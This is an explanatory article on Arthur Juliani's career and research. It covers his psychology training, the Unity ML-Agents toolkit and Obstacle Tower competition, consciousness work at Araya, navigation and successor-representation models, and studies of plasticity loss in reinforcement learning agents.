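# Arthur Juliani's career and research in neuroscience, reinforcement learning and consciousness

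## Education, employers and collaborators

Arthur William Juliani is a researcher who combines psychology, neuroscience, machine learning and philosophy. He has degrees in psychology. He helped start the ML-Agents toolkit at the video game software company Unity Technologies, studied theories of consciousness at the Tokyo company Araya, and then was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. By February 2026 he was publishing from the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica, California. His papers range from a 2013 study of older adults to a 2025 argument that mortality could help artificial agents learn to look after others.

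Much of this work draws on reinforcement learning and the cognitive map. Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, so that it learns which actions bring the most reward over time. A dog learns to sit on command in much the same way, by trying things until one earns a treat, without anyone explaining the rule. In the computer version, the learner is a program called an agent, which observes and acts in an environment (usually a simulated world), and the reward is a number.

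Juliani's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Acting with Predictive Cognitive Maps* (2020), is about cognitive maps, which are internal models of how places or states connect. People, animals and agents can use these maps to plan and find their way. For example, someone who finds the usual road to work closed can use one to get there by a new combination of side streets. Edward Tolman proposed the idea in 1948, and researchers now use the term for much more than physical space. Ida Momennejad, a coauthor of Juliani's who works at Microsoft Research, applies it in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines* (2024) to the relational structure that a learner picks up from any kind of experience. Momennejad argues that the brain stores this structure as predictions at several scales.

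A cognitive map is useful in reinforcement learning because it lets a learner plan a new route when the goal moves. A learner that has only memorized which turns led to reward must largely start again.

### Psychology in North Carolina and Oregon

Juliani earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at North Carolina State University in 2013. As a student he worked as a research assistant in the LACElab, which studies cognition and human factors (how people manage with tasks and machines), and he discussed that time on the podcast Datacast. The list of publications on his website begins in the same year with a conference paper he wrote with William Leidheiser, Anne McLaughlin and two others. They reported that cognitive ability predicts how well older adults do at a complex task, and that social interaction alters this relationship. The CV printed with his dissertation also lists a data science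 internship at Duke University in 2013.

Juliani went to the University of Oregon straight after college. He earned a master of science in psychology there in 2015 and a doctorate in psychology in December 2020. Datacast introduced him as a doctoral candidate in cognitive neuroscience, which describes what he studied but not the formal subject of his degrees. He was a graduate teaching fellow from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 the chipmaker Nvidia awarded him a GPU grant. Researchers train neural networks on GPUs, or graphics processors, so the grant is an early sign of his interest in neural networks.

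Margaret Sereno was his advisor and chaired his dissertation committee, and he thanked her for her support "as my interests and career goals continued to develop". His master's study, published in 2016, tested how well people find their way through virtual landscapes. His dissertation combined an experiment of this kind with neural network models of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. He has published with Sereno over a longer span than with any other collaborator. Their joint papers include a 2019 conference abstract with Joseph Yaconelli, on combining a view of space centered on one's own body with one centered on the outside world, and a 2023 paper, published more than two years after Juliani left Oregon, on agents that represent "what" and "where" separately.

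The virtual landscapes came from a collaboration with Richard Taylor's group. Taylor, Alexander Bies and Cooper Boydston worked with Sereno and Juliani on fractals, patterns that repeat similar detail at ever finer scales, as coastlines do. Besides the navigation study, the five published a 2016 abstract on how accurately people can tell where they are in landscapes of differing fractal complexity. In 2018 Taylor led a paper, with Juliani as second author, that applied the group's ideas about fractals to architecture. Taylor also sat on Juliani's doctoral committee as its institutional representative.

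### The blog and the job at Unity

While at Oregon, Juliani wrote a series of Medium posts called "Simple Reinforcement Learning in TensorFlow". TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building and training neural networks. In the Datacast interview, the series comes up after his master's thesis and before his decision to join Unity, which suggests he began it between 2015 and 2017. The technical publisher O'Reilly then published his article "Reinforcement learning for complex goals, using TensorFlow" on 2 August 2017. The biography on O'Reilly's *Arthur Juliani* page describes him as a doctoral student at Oregon and does not mention Unity.

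The blog covered much more than code. He used an episode of *SpongeBob SquarePants* to explain generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. In another post he asked whether reinforcement learning or simulated evolution is better for producing capable agents, and answered that nature uses both. He also covered successor representations, which describe a situation by the situations likely to follow it. A chapter of his dissertation compares ways for an agent to learn routes with these representations.

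Juliani's CV lists him as a senior research engineer at Unity from 2017 to 2020, while Datacast gives his title as senior machine learning engineer. He worked there full-time while continuing his doctorate part-time. The starting year is fairly certain, though the month is unknown. The end date is less certain because he wrote the CV for a dissertation that Oregon accepted in December 2020, so "2020" may mean only that he was still at Unity when he wrote it.

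On his website, Juliani describes himself as one of the founding developers of ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in worlds built with Unity's game software. He also led the project behind Obstacle Tower, a game-like test for learning agents, and its public competition. Vincent-Pierre Berges was a coauthor on both projects from the start. Ervin Teng seems to have joined a little later. The computer science bibliography dblp doesn't list Teng in its 2018 entry for the ML-Agents paper or on the Obstacle Tower preprint, but it includes him on the Obstacle Tower paper that appeared at a conference in 2019. Juliani's own list now gives Teng as third author of the ML-Agents paper. Danny Lange was an author on both papers, and Ahmed Khalifa and Julian Togelius joined for Obstacle Tower.

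### Araya and Microsoft Research

Juliani's website gives no dates for his positions, so the rest of the chronology depends on the affiliations listed on his papers. The crucial paper is *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022), which is about whether consciousness and intelligence go together. The first version, a preprint dated 24 March 2022, lists Araya as Juliani's only affiliation and gives an Araya email address for him. A revised version, ready by July 2022, lists Microsoft Research in New York first and Araya second, and gives a Microsoft email address.

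Authors who change jobs while a paper is under review often keep the employer where they did the work and add the new one. The two versions therefore suggest that he moved from Araya to Microsoft between late March and July 2022, or perhaps a few weeks earlier if the preprint's affiliation was already out of date. His December 2020 CV doesn't list Araya, which suggests he joined between about then and March 2022. If he joined near the start of that period, he stayed about a year and a half.

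At Araya, Juliani led two projects on how far current neural network designs already perform the functions that theories of consciousness describe. His main colleagues there were Ryota Kanai, Shuntaro Sasai and Kai Arulkumaran, who all coauthored the 2022 paper comparing three of these theories. Kanai had a theoretical stake in the subject, since one of the three, information generation theory, comes from work that he and others published in 2019. Kanai and Sasai also wrote a shorter 2022 paper with Juliani, which treats a neural network design called the Perceiver as a workspace for sharing information, of the kind that another theory of consciousness proposes. Arulkumaran continued to work with Juliani into 2024, when Rousslan Dossa led a paper on building and testing an agent with such a workspace.

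Juliani's ties to Araya continued for at least two years after his job there ended. *Remembering Transformer for Continual Learning* (Sun, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2024) lists him only at Microsoft Research, but three of his four co-authors, including Kanai, have Araya affiliations. The paper addresses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Its method draws on an account of memory in which the hippocampus takes in new material quickly and the cortex stores it for the long term. The team left a pretrained image-recognition network unchanged and added a small module, called an adapter, for each new task. They paired each adapter with a second small network that learned to reconstruct the images of that task. For each new image, the system used the adapter whose paired network reconstructed the image with the least error, so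 nobody had to specify the task.

In tests where the network learned the categories of an image collection a few at a time, the method beat the next best by 15.90%, and on one of those tests it cut the memory footprint to about a fiftieth. Juliani was third of the five authors, and Kanai and Jun Sakuma jointly supervised the work. It is impossible to tell from an author list how much of the design was Juliani's, but his dissertation had centered on the hippocampus.

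Juliani held a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft. He has said its aim was to use reinforcement learning with deep neural networks to model how people with and without mental disorders form beliefs and make decisions. The longer-term goal was to better understand these disorders and possible treatments, including psychedelic-assisted therapy, meditation and neurofeedback, in which patients learn to regulate their own brain activity by watching a live measurement of it.

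Juliani worked with Momennejad, Stephanie Milani and seven others on a 2023 paper about how people judge whether a video game character moves like a human. He and Jordan Ash wrote a 2024 paper on how agents trained by reinforcement learning lose plasticity, the capacity of a brain or an artificial network to keep learning from new experience. Ash's Microsoft profile lists deep learning and sequential decision making as research interests.

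Adam Safron became Juliani's most frequent coauthor on psychiatric research. In 2024 Safron, Juliani and Kanai published a theory of mental disorder that draws on deep learning. Another 2024 paper, which Juliani wrote with Veronica Chelu, Laura Graesser and a fourth author, used simulated brain activity to study how psychedelic drugs might work as treatment. In 2025 Safron led a paper known as ALBUS, on how psychedelics alter beliefs, with Juliani as second author and Nicco Reggente as third.

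### The most recent affiliation

The ALBUS paper lists the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies among its affiliations. The institute is Juliani's only affiliation in the February 2026 revision of *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a paper from October 2025 that he wrote with Christov-Moore, Reggente, Safron, Damasio and others.

His website conflicts with this, since in June 2026 it still introduced him as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. But the site looks neglected, as its list of publications stops at ALBUS and leaves out the October 2025 paper. A researcher can also belong to a small institute while holding a main job elsewhere, but the revised paper doesn't list Microsoft, and authors normally take some care over their affiliation when revising a paper. It is likely that Juliani had left Microsoft by February 2026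 and was based at the institute from then on. His title there and the date his fellowship ended are unknown.

The 2025 paper also returns to Juliani's earlier interest in Martin Heidegger. Its argument starts from two conditions of having a body: an agent is part of the world it acts in, and it will drift towards breakdown or death unless it acts to prevent this. The paper calls these conditions "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death", terms from Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Juliani had recommended that book to Datacast's listeners while he worked at Unity, and he had opened his dissertation on cognitive maps with a passage from it about how people come to know a room by living in it rather than measuring it.

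## Experiments and models of how people and agents find their way

Juliani's first navigation study, *Navigation performance in virtual environments varies with fractal dimension of landscape* (2016), tested whether the roughness of a landscape affects how well people find things in it. He and his coauthors measured roughness by fractal dimension, or D. For a line on a page, D runs from 1 for a smooth line to 2 for one so crinkled that it fills the page. If a shape consists of N smaller copies of itself, each r times the size of the whole, D is log N / log (1/r). The Koch curve, which looks like the edge of a snowflake, consists of four copies at a third of the size, so its D is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26.

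*The Implications of Fractal Fluency for Biophilic Architecture* (Taylor, Juliani and colleagues, 2018) describes the theory behind the study. Natural scenes have D values from 1.1 to 1.9, but the most common patterns lie between 1.3 and 1.5. The group proposes that human vision has adapted to this middle range, so people should perform visual tasks best with patterns in that range.

To test this, the team generated landscapes by computer, which let them set D precisely. Each landscape was 200 meters across, with flat ground and fractal hills up to 50 meters high. Seventy-four participants moved through these landscapes in first person with a PlayStation controller and tried to find a goal, such as a coconut, as quickly as they could. Some conditions included a topographic map that marked the goal, and some included a second coconut as a decoy. In others the team buried the goal. The team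 scored accuracy by whether participants reached the real goal before the decoy, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

When participants used a map to find a buried goal, they were most accurate at D = 1.3. A combined measure of speed and accuracy also peaked in the middle range of D.

The peak fits the theory, though it falls at the bottom of the predicted range. A simpler explanation is that a very smooth landscape has few landmarks to match against a map, while a very rough one has many that look alike. People would then do best in between even if their vision weren't specially adapted to nature. The experiment can show that performance changes with D, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

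D also leaves out some of the information a navigator needs. Shamsyeh Zahedi and Zeil (2018), in *Fractal dimension and the navigational information provided by natural scenes*, used panoramic images from five outdoor locations to measure how much a view changes as the viewer turns, a change insects can use as a compass. Scenes with higher D generally gave less information about direction, but two places with similar D could differ greatly, partly because D doesn't measure the orientation of edges. A vertical line and a horizontal line have the same D, but only the vertical one helps a turning viewer. People rely more than insects do on recognizing objects, so the measure may fit them less well.

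It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this kind of search. *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks* tested the same people on four navigation tasks and found few correlations between their scores. A landscape that makes a map easier to read may therefore do little to help someone learn a route without one. A much larger study, *Entropy and a sub-group of geometric measures of paths predict the navigability* (2022), compared 58 spatial measures using data from 10,626 people in 45 virtual environments. The useful predictors of navigability included the geometry of the available paths, which a single number for roughness doesn't capture.

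### The successor representation

The landscape study measured performance, but it didn't reveal what kind of internal map people were using. Juliani took up that question in his dissertation. One candidate is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 and on which Juliani wrote a tutorial. For each state, such as a place in a maze, it stores the expected number of future visits to every state, and later visits count for less. In symbols:

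M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

Here, s is the current state, s′ is a possible future state, and t counts steps from now. 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of a visit by the same factor for each step into the future. To find the value of a state, the learner multiplies each entry in that state's row by the reward in the corresponding state and adds the results.

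For example, suppose a corridor runs from A to B to C and ends there, with a discount of 0.9 per step. Someone at A is there now and will reach B in one step and C in two, so the row for A is 1, 0.9, 0.81. A reward of 10 at C gives A a value of 0.81 × 10, or 8.1.

| Starting place | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Value if 10 is at C | Value if 10 is at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 9 |
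| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If the reward moves to B, the learner can recalculate every value without walking the corridor again. But if the way from B to C is blocked, the stored visits to C are wrong, and the learner has to correct them through experience. The entries also depend on the learner's habits, so they contain little information about a side passage it never takes.

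As Gershman (2020) describes in *Predictive Maps in the Brain*, this places the method between two better-known kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores only how good its options have proved, while a model-based learner works out the consequences of its actions from a model of the world. Gershman argues that such a predictive map explains many features of how the hippocampus represents space. Replaying past experience can help with the blocked corridor, because the learner can update its map without physically repeating each journey. An invited talk at a NeurIPS machine learning workshop, *Predictive Cognitive Maps with Multi-scale Successor Representations and Replay*, covered models that do this.

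Juliani's models use the successor representation to choose actions, but not to build the map. A neural network first learns a code for each place by predicting observations, and a successor algorithm then learns which places follow which. The usual multiply-and-add step fails when the network's code is a set of probabilities spread over several places. Juliani replaced it with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the corridor, with the goal at C, the values are about 0.52 at A, about 0.67 at B and exactly 1 at C, so they still rise toward the goal. The change works only when one place is rewarded at a time.

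### Separate codes for "what" and "where"

The network's design came from research on the hippocampus. In the 1970s John O'Keefe found place cells there, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. People with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories of their experiences and to imagine coherent new experiences. Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire proposed in 2009 that the region does one job in all these cases, constructing coherent sequences of experience.

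In his dissertation, Juliani compared this proposed system with generative temporal models, neural networks that learn to produce plausible sequences of observations. He built a series of increasingly complex models. The simplest model developed units resembling place cells and others resembling time cells, which fire at a particular moment in a task.

*A Biologically-Inspired Dual Stream World Model* (Juliani and Sereno, 2022) describes a more complex version, a network with one code for "what" the agent observes and another for "where" it is. Similarly, a shopper in a new branch of a familiar supermarket chain finds the same aisles but with the stock moved.

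At each step, the network encodes the current observation as a "what" code and a "where" code and stores the pair in memory, indexed by the "where" code. It then uses the current "where" code and the agent's next action to predict the next "where" code. It finds the five "where" codes in memory most similar to this prediction, blends the "what" codes stored with them, and turns the result into a predicted picture.

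Training reduces three differences: between the predicted and actual picture, between the predicted and true position, and between the "where" code the network predicts and the one it infers on arrival. A fourth term penalizes codes that concentrate too heavily on a few units.

After training, many "where" units responded to one small area of the maze, much as place cells do. This is weaker evidence about the brain than it may seem, because the training data included the agent's true position, which no animal receives as a label. The code also had only 49 units for an 11 by 11 grid, so having each unit represent a small area was a natural solution. Juliani and Sereno expected this kind of result, but note that it wasn't guaranteed, because the observations also contained a lot of non-spatial detail.

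One advantage of training on position is that it gives the "where" code a definite function. *ReGraph* (2026), a paper on the brain's visual "what" and "where" pathways, criticizes an earlier two-stream model for leaving the role of each stream unclear.

Juliani and Sereno tested the network in four maze layouts. Random red and green patterns covered the floor, and the agent could see only a 5-by-5 window around itself. In mazes with familiar layouts but new patterns, the agent explored for 30 steps and the network then predicted the next 20 observations. Its average error was 6.03, against 8.75 for a standard world model with a single code. The standard model usually predicted the walls correctly but not the floor pattern.

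In the second test, agents had 100 attempts to find a hidden goal, which moved after the 50th. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over the last 20 attempts. One agent also used a method called Dyna to practice on routes generated by the network. Another received its exact position instead of a learned code.

| Maze | Shortest route | Standard model | Dual-stream | Dual-stream with Dyna | Exact position |
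|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 32.1 | 5.81 | 5.0 | 7.76 |
| Four rooms | 7 | 99.0 | 23.93 | 7.04 | 8.64 |
| Ring | 5 | 99.0 | 23.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hallways | 5 | 79.22 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Juliani and Sereno concluded that the dual-stream code matched or beat exact position in all four mazes. That is roughly true of the medians, but the averages favor exact position in the four rooms and the ring. Each agent had only five training runs. The dual-stream agent's ring average of 23.8 is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so it seems to have learned well but unreliably. Adding imagined practice, using Dyna, removed the problem. However, the exact-position agent had no imagined practice, so the results don't establish whether the dual-stream code would still win if both agents had it.

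In the dissertation, Juliani extended the dual-stream model to 3D mazes that the agent saw from its own viewpoint. He also built other models, including one with three streams, to handle changes in the layout itself.

### Comparing agents with people

In the dissertation's last experiment, people and agents did the same kind of task, searching for a hidden goal in a realistic 3D landscape. Juliani changed the environment during the task because different kinds of learners should react differently. A purely model-free learner would tend to persist with old habits, while a model-based one could replan as soon as it discovered the change. People's behavior suggested a mixture of the two. An agent using a learned code resembling place cells adapted similarly. Juliani and Sereno returned to the subject in a 2023 paper listed on Juliani's website, *Human-like Task Adaptation in Artificial Agents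 with 'What' and 'Where' Representations*. As the title indicates, they concluded that agents with these two separate codes adapt to changed tasks much as people do.

At Microsoft, Juliani worked on a different kind of comparison, in which people judged how human an agent looked. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) compared human players with three agents in a commercial combat game, simplified so that a character only had to reach a target. The "symbolic" agent received a short numerical description of its situation, and the "hybrid" agent also received an image. The "reward-shaping" agent was a version of the hybrid agent that lost reward for swinging the camera sharply, hitting walls or moving slowly, and could turn by finer amounts. All three learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill couldn't explain the judgments.

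The team recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, each pair showing one person and one agent, and chose which "navigates more like a human would in the real world". An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Passed? |
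|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | No |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | No |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Yes |

A typical judge correctly picked the human in five of six pairs with the first two agents, but in three of six with the reward-shaping agent. The middle half of judges got between two and four of those last six pairs right, as would be expected from guessing at random. Experience with video games didn't predict accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since judges were about equally confident with the symbolic and reward-shaping agents.

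The researchers also analyzed 395 written explanations. Judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and apparent purpose. The more accurate judges tended to treat smoothness as a sign of a human, while the less accurate more often treated it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move perfectly. The question also caused confusion. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, two were clearly about how people move in real life, and 40 were unclear.

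The result is good evidence that simple changes to an agent's rewards and controls can make its movement look more human in short clips. It is less certain that the agent would pass in general, because every judge in a given comparison saw the same six pairs of videos. More judges would make the estimate for those clips more precise but wouldn't test the agent on new ones.

Such judgments also don't establish that an agent navigates by the same means as a person. The reward-shaping agent had the same inputs, network and learning algorithm as the hybrid agent that failed, and the changes made to it did not give it a more human kind of map. Judges could only watch; they could not block a route or move the target to see what the agent did next. Juliani's dissertation experiment included such changes, which makes it a better test of how an agent works, although different mechanisms can still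 adapt in similar ways.

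## Software, a public competition and tests of learning agents

Juliani's navigation studies depended on simulated worlds, and the ML-Agents toolkit he helped build at Unity lets other people make their own. A developer starts with a scene, a game level made up of objects such as floors, walls and balls. Attaching an "Agent" component to one of these objects turns it into a learner, as Juliani, Berges and colleagues explain in *Unity* (2018). The developer then gives the agent sensors, which supply camera images, distances to nearby objects or lists of numbers. A short script sets when the agent earns a reward and when each attempt ends.

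In one of the toolkit's examples, the agent is a platform that has to keep a ball from rolling off. At each decision, Unity sends eight numbers describing the agent's situation to the learning code, a separate program written in Python. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then chooses how to tilt the platform. Unity carries out the tilt, calculates where the ball goes, and sends back new observations and a reward. The learning code improves the policy over many such exchanges. It can learn from several platforms at once, and some simulations can run at up to 100 times normal speed. After training, the developer can put the neural network inside the game, which then runs without Python.

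Juliani and colleagues argued that earlier simulators were limiting research. The Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used test, had simple graphics and no realistic physics, and they ran the same way every time. DeepMind Lab and VizDoom ran on old shooting-game software, so they looked dated and offered only a first-person view. Project Malmo had Minecraft's blocky graphics and crude physics. MuJoCo simulated physics well, but its graphics were limited and it was hard to create or remove objects during a run.

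In the paper's classification of simulators, Unity with ML-Agents is the only example in the most flexible category. All eleven authors worked at Unity, so they had an interest in that conclusion. They acknowledged that the rival Unreal engine could do the same job if it had a similar research interface, and that a Unity simulation needs more memory than an Atari game. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022), which describes a common interface for different simulators, notes that ML-Agents is of little use for environments made outside Unity.

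### The curiosity reward and the toolkit today

Some tasks give no reward until the agent has done several things right. In the toolkit's Pyramids example, the agent must press a button to make a pyramid appear, find the pyramid, knock it over and reach the gold brick from the top. An agent that moves at random rarely gets that far. ML-Agents therefore includes an optional curiosity reward. The agent learns to predict what will come next and gets extra reward when its prediction is wrong.

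For example, suppose the extra reward is a tenth of the prediction error. The first time the agent presses the button, it has not learned to expect a pyramid, so the error might be 5 and the extra reward 0.5. After many presses, the error might fall to 0.2 and the extra reward to 0.02, so the agent gains more by trying something new, such as pushing the pyramid. The method can also distract an agent from its task. Random static on a television never becomes predictable, so an agent could keep earning the extra reward just by watching it.

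Unity still maintains the toolkit. Version 4.0.0 came out in August 2025, and Unity's *Changelog* (2026) lists three more releases up to April 2026, which mostly fix bugs and keep ML-Agents working with newer software. Releases in 2021 added more for researchers, including a method for training agents to work in groups.

Unity calls the toolkit "one of our most downloaded packages" in *Help Shape the Future of ML Agents!*, a request for feedback, but gives no figure. People were still discussing the toolkit on Unity's forum in March 2026. In replies to Unity's *ML-Agents 4.0.0 is now available!*, a user reported that training had become about six times slower on a Mac but not on a Windows machine.

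### Obstacle Tower

Juliani's team used ML-Agents to build Obstacle Tower, a game that tests whether agents can handle levels they have never played. The character climbs a tower in which each floor is harder than the last. A program generates the floors from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same tower (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, *Obstacle Tower*, 2019). The program first plans a sequence of tasks, such as finding a key, solving a puzzle and unlocking the door to the stairs. It then arranges these tasks as rooms on a grid, fills each room from a template, and chooses the lighting and one of five visual themes.

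The agent sees a 168-by-168-pixel image of the character and its surroundings, the number of keys it holds and the time left. It can move forward or back, move left or right, turn the camera and jump, which gives 54 possible combinations. An attempt ends if the character falls into a pit, hits an enemy or runs out of time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each completed floor. Another version also gives 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key.

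Juliani and colleagues proposed three tests. The easiest uses the same tower for training and testing. For "weak generalization", an agent trains on 100 towers and then plays five new ones. For "strong generalization", the new towers also have a visual theme absent from training.

Fifteen Unity employees volunteered and trained by playing for five minutes. The team also trained agents with two standard algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, learns from experience the agent has just collected and limits how much each update can change its behavior. Rainbow stores older experience and learns from it repeatedly. The team used each algorithm to train one agent on a single tower and another on 100 towers, for 20 million steps. The table gives the average number of floors completed in the first version of the game, which had 25 floors.

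| Test | People | PPO, one tower | PPO, 100 towers | Rainbow, one tower | Rainbow, 100 towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tower | 15.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New towers | 15.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New towers and theme | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The Rainbow agent trained on one tower did best on that tower but completed only one floor on new ones, so it had probably memorized a route. Training on 100 towers raised its score on new towers to 3.4. With the new theme, that score fell by about three-quarters, compared with about 40% for people.

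Locked doors first appear on floor 5, where the agents trained on many towers got stuck. Juliani and colleagues suggested that these agents lacked the long-term memory to keep track of which doors were locked.

The large gap between people and agents doesn't measure learning ability alone, because people already knew what doors and keys are for, whereas the agents had to learn this from pixels and rewards. The team also used the algorithms' default settings for Atari games, so better-tuned agents might have scored higher. The competition soon showed that agents could do much better.

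### The 2019 competition

The Obstacle Tower Challenge opened on 11 February 2019 and closed to entries on 15 July. Under Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Official Rules*, adults from most countries could enter alone or in teams of up to four, but Unity's employees could not enter. Entrants could submit as many agents as they liked. Unity ranked the agents by the average floor they reached in five towers whose seeds it kept secret. The first round used the 25-floor game, and up to 50 teams could advance. First prize included $12,000 in cash, and the prizes were worth about $102,500 in total.

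More than 350 teams submitted over 2,000 entries in the first round, according to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*. Forty-four met the qualifying standard of five floors. For the second round, Unity extended the tower to 100 floors and added enemies, more complex layouts and televisions that might distract agents trained with a curiosity reward.

Alex Nichol won with an average of 19.4 floors, followed by the team Compscience.org with 16 and Songbin Choi with 13.2. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, Nichol first trained a network to recognize objects such as boxes and doors, which gave the agent a record of what it had recently seen. The agent then learned to imitate recordings of people playing. Finally, Nichol improved the agent with a version of PPO that penalized it for straying too far from the imitated behavior.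 Compscience.org trained its agent for 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as the original test agents received.

Juliani and colleagues report that experts averaged 50 floors, so Nichol's winning agent was far worse than the experts, although Unity compared it to "experienced human players". The agent was better than the beginners, but that comparison is rough because they had played the earlier, 25-floor version.

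Later scores are hard to find. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) describes an agent that learned without recordings of human play. The competition's top six entries had all used such recordings, according to the paper. *GlyphBench* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, still cites Obstacle Tower. The competition scores show what agents could do in 2019, and today's agents might do much better.

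Nichol's result is good evidence of weak generalization, because his agent couldn't have memorized towers it had never played. It doesn't establish strong generalization, which Unity left out of the contest because its own agents had done so badly at it. Five towers are also a small sample, and every entry in a round faced the same five, so teams that submitted repeatedly could have favored changes that happened to suit those towers. The floors also get harder, so an agent that reaches floor 20 isn't simply twice as good as one that reaches floor 10.

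A score of this kind also measures only what an agent has learned by the end of training. At Microsoft Research, Juliani studied whether an agent can keep learning when its environment changes.

### Plasticity loss

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined agents that become worse at learning as training continues. On-policy agents, such as those trained with PPO, learn from data collected with their own current policy. Suppose one agent trains on task A and then on task B, while another trains only on B. If the first ends up worse at B, it has lost plasticity. This differs from overfitting, in which an agent improves on its training tasks but gets worse at new ones, because an agent that has lost plasticity struggles with the training tasks too.

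The main experiments used a maze from Neuro-Nav, a software library that Juliani released in 2022 with Sereno, Momennejad and two others. The library is for "neurally plausible" reinforcement learning, meaning methods that could resemble learning in the brain. The maze is a simple grid where an agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels, which add 1 point each, and avoid red ones, which subtract a point. The walls and jewels differ from one maze to another.

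Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents for ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes, and made one of three changes between rounds:

- **Permute:** they shuffled the parts of the agent's image in a new way, so that it had to learn again what it was seeing.
- **Window:** they replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones of the same kind.
- **Expand:** they added 100 new mazes and kept the old ones, which gave 1,000 by the last round.

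They compared agents that kept learning with agents whose networks they reset completely before each round. With the first two changes, the agents that kept learning did worse. This is surprising for "window", since one might expect practice on similar mazes to help. With "expand", earlier training helped somewhat on the training mazes, but the agents that kept learning did worse on unfamiliar mazes than those that were reset.

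Juliani and Ash then tested remedies that other researchers had proposed, mostly for other kinds of learning. The table summarizes the results from the maze.

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer reset | Replaces the network's last layer between rounds | Failed with all three changes |
| Plasticity injection | Adds a fresh, trainable part to the last layer | Did worse than no remedy with all three |
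| CReLU | Changes how units respond, so that they don't stop learning | Worked with "window" and "expand" only |
| ReDo | Resets inactive units | Helped somewhat, but did worse than no remedy with "expand" |
| LayerNorm | Rescales the signals within each layer | Solved the problem in training, but not reliably on new mazes |
| L2 regularization | Penalizes large weights | Helped with all three |
| Regenerative regularization | Penalizes weights for moving far from their starting values | Helped with all three |
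| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks the weights and adds a little randomness | Helped with all three |

Weights are the adjustable numbers in a network. The best results came from combining LayerNorm with a gentle form of shrink and perturb, which changes every weight slightly after each update:

new weight = (1 − β) × current weight + β × random starting weight

They set β to one millionth, so a weight that received no other changes would keep about 37% of its original value after a million updates. The network slowly loses old values that training doesn't renew, without the disruption of a sudden reset.

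The results were similar in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Juliani and Ash also tried two remedies, regenerative regularization and the gentle version of shrink and perturb, in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent sees new kinds of rooms as it explores. Over 20 runs, both remedies led to higher rewards than standard training.

Agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity, as did those with more "dead" units, which no longer respond to any input. Both correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.05). When a statistical model included five measures, weight size still predicted training performance (p < 0.01) but the number of dead units didn't. For performance on new mazes, only the number of dead units remained a significant predictor. Juliani and Ash note that these correlations don't prove what causes the loss. The ranking of remedies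 is also somewhat uncertain, because each maze result averages only five runs and the researchers chose the settings using the "permute" change alone. A remedy that did badly with another change might have done better with settings chosen for that change.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (October 2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how far to turn a robot's joint. These agents typically choose each action at random from a bell curve, whose width, σ, determines how much they experiment and often shrinks during training. The researchers proved that under certain conditions a smaller σ makes learning with PPO less stable. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ or faster, and the curvature of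 the quantity that PPO tries to improve grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ therefore at least doubles the gradient and roughly quadruples the curvature, so an update of the usual size can overshoot and make the agent worse.

Grieco and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose slipperiness changed every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed after about four million steps. L2 regularization prevented the collapse and kept σ from shrinking as far. The team then trained standard PPO without L2 regularization but made σ follow the same course as in the regularized runs. The robot did about equally well, which suggests that L2 regularization had worked mainly by preserving experimentation. Making the updates smaller also prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

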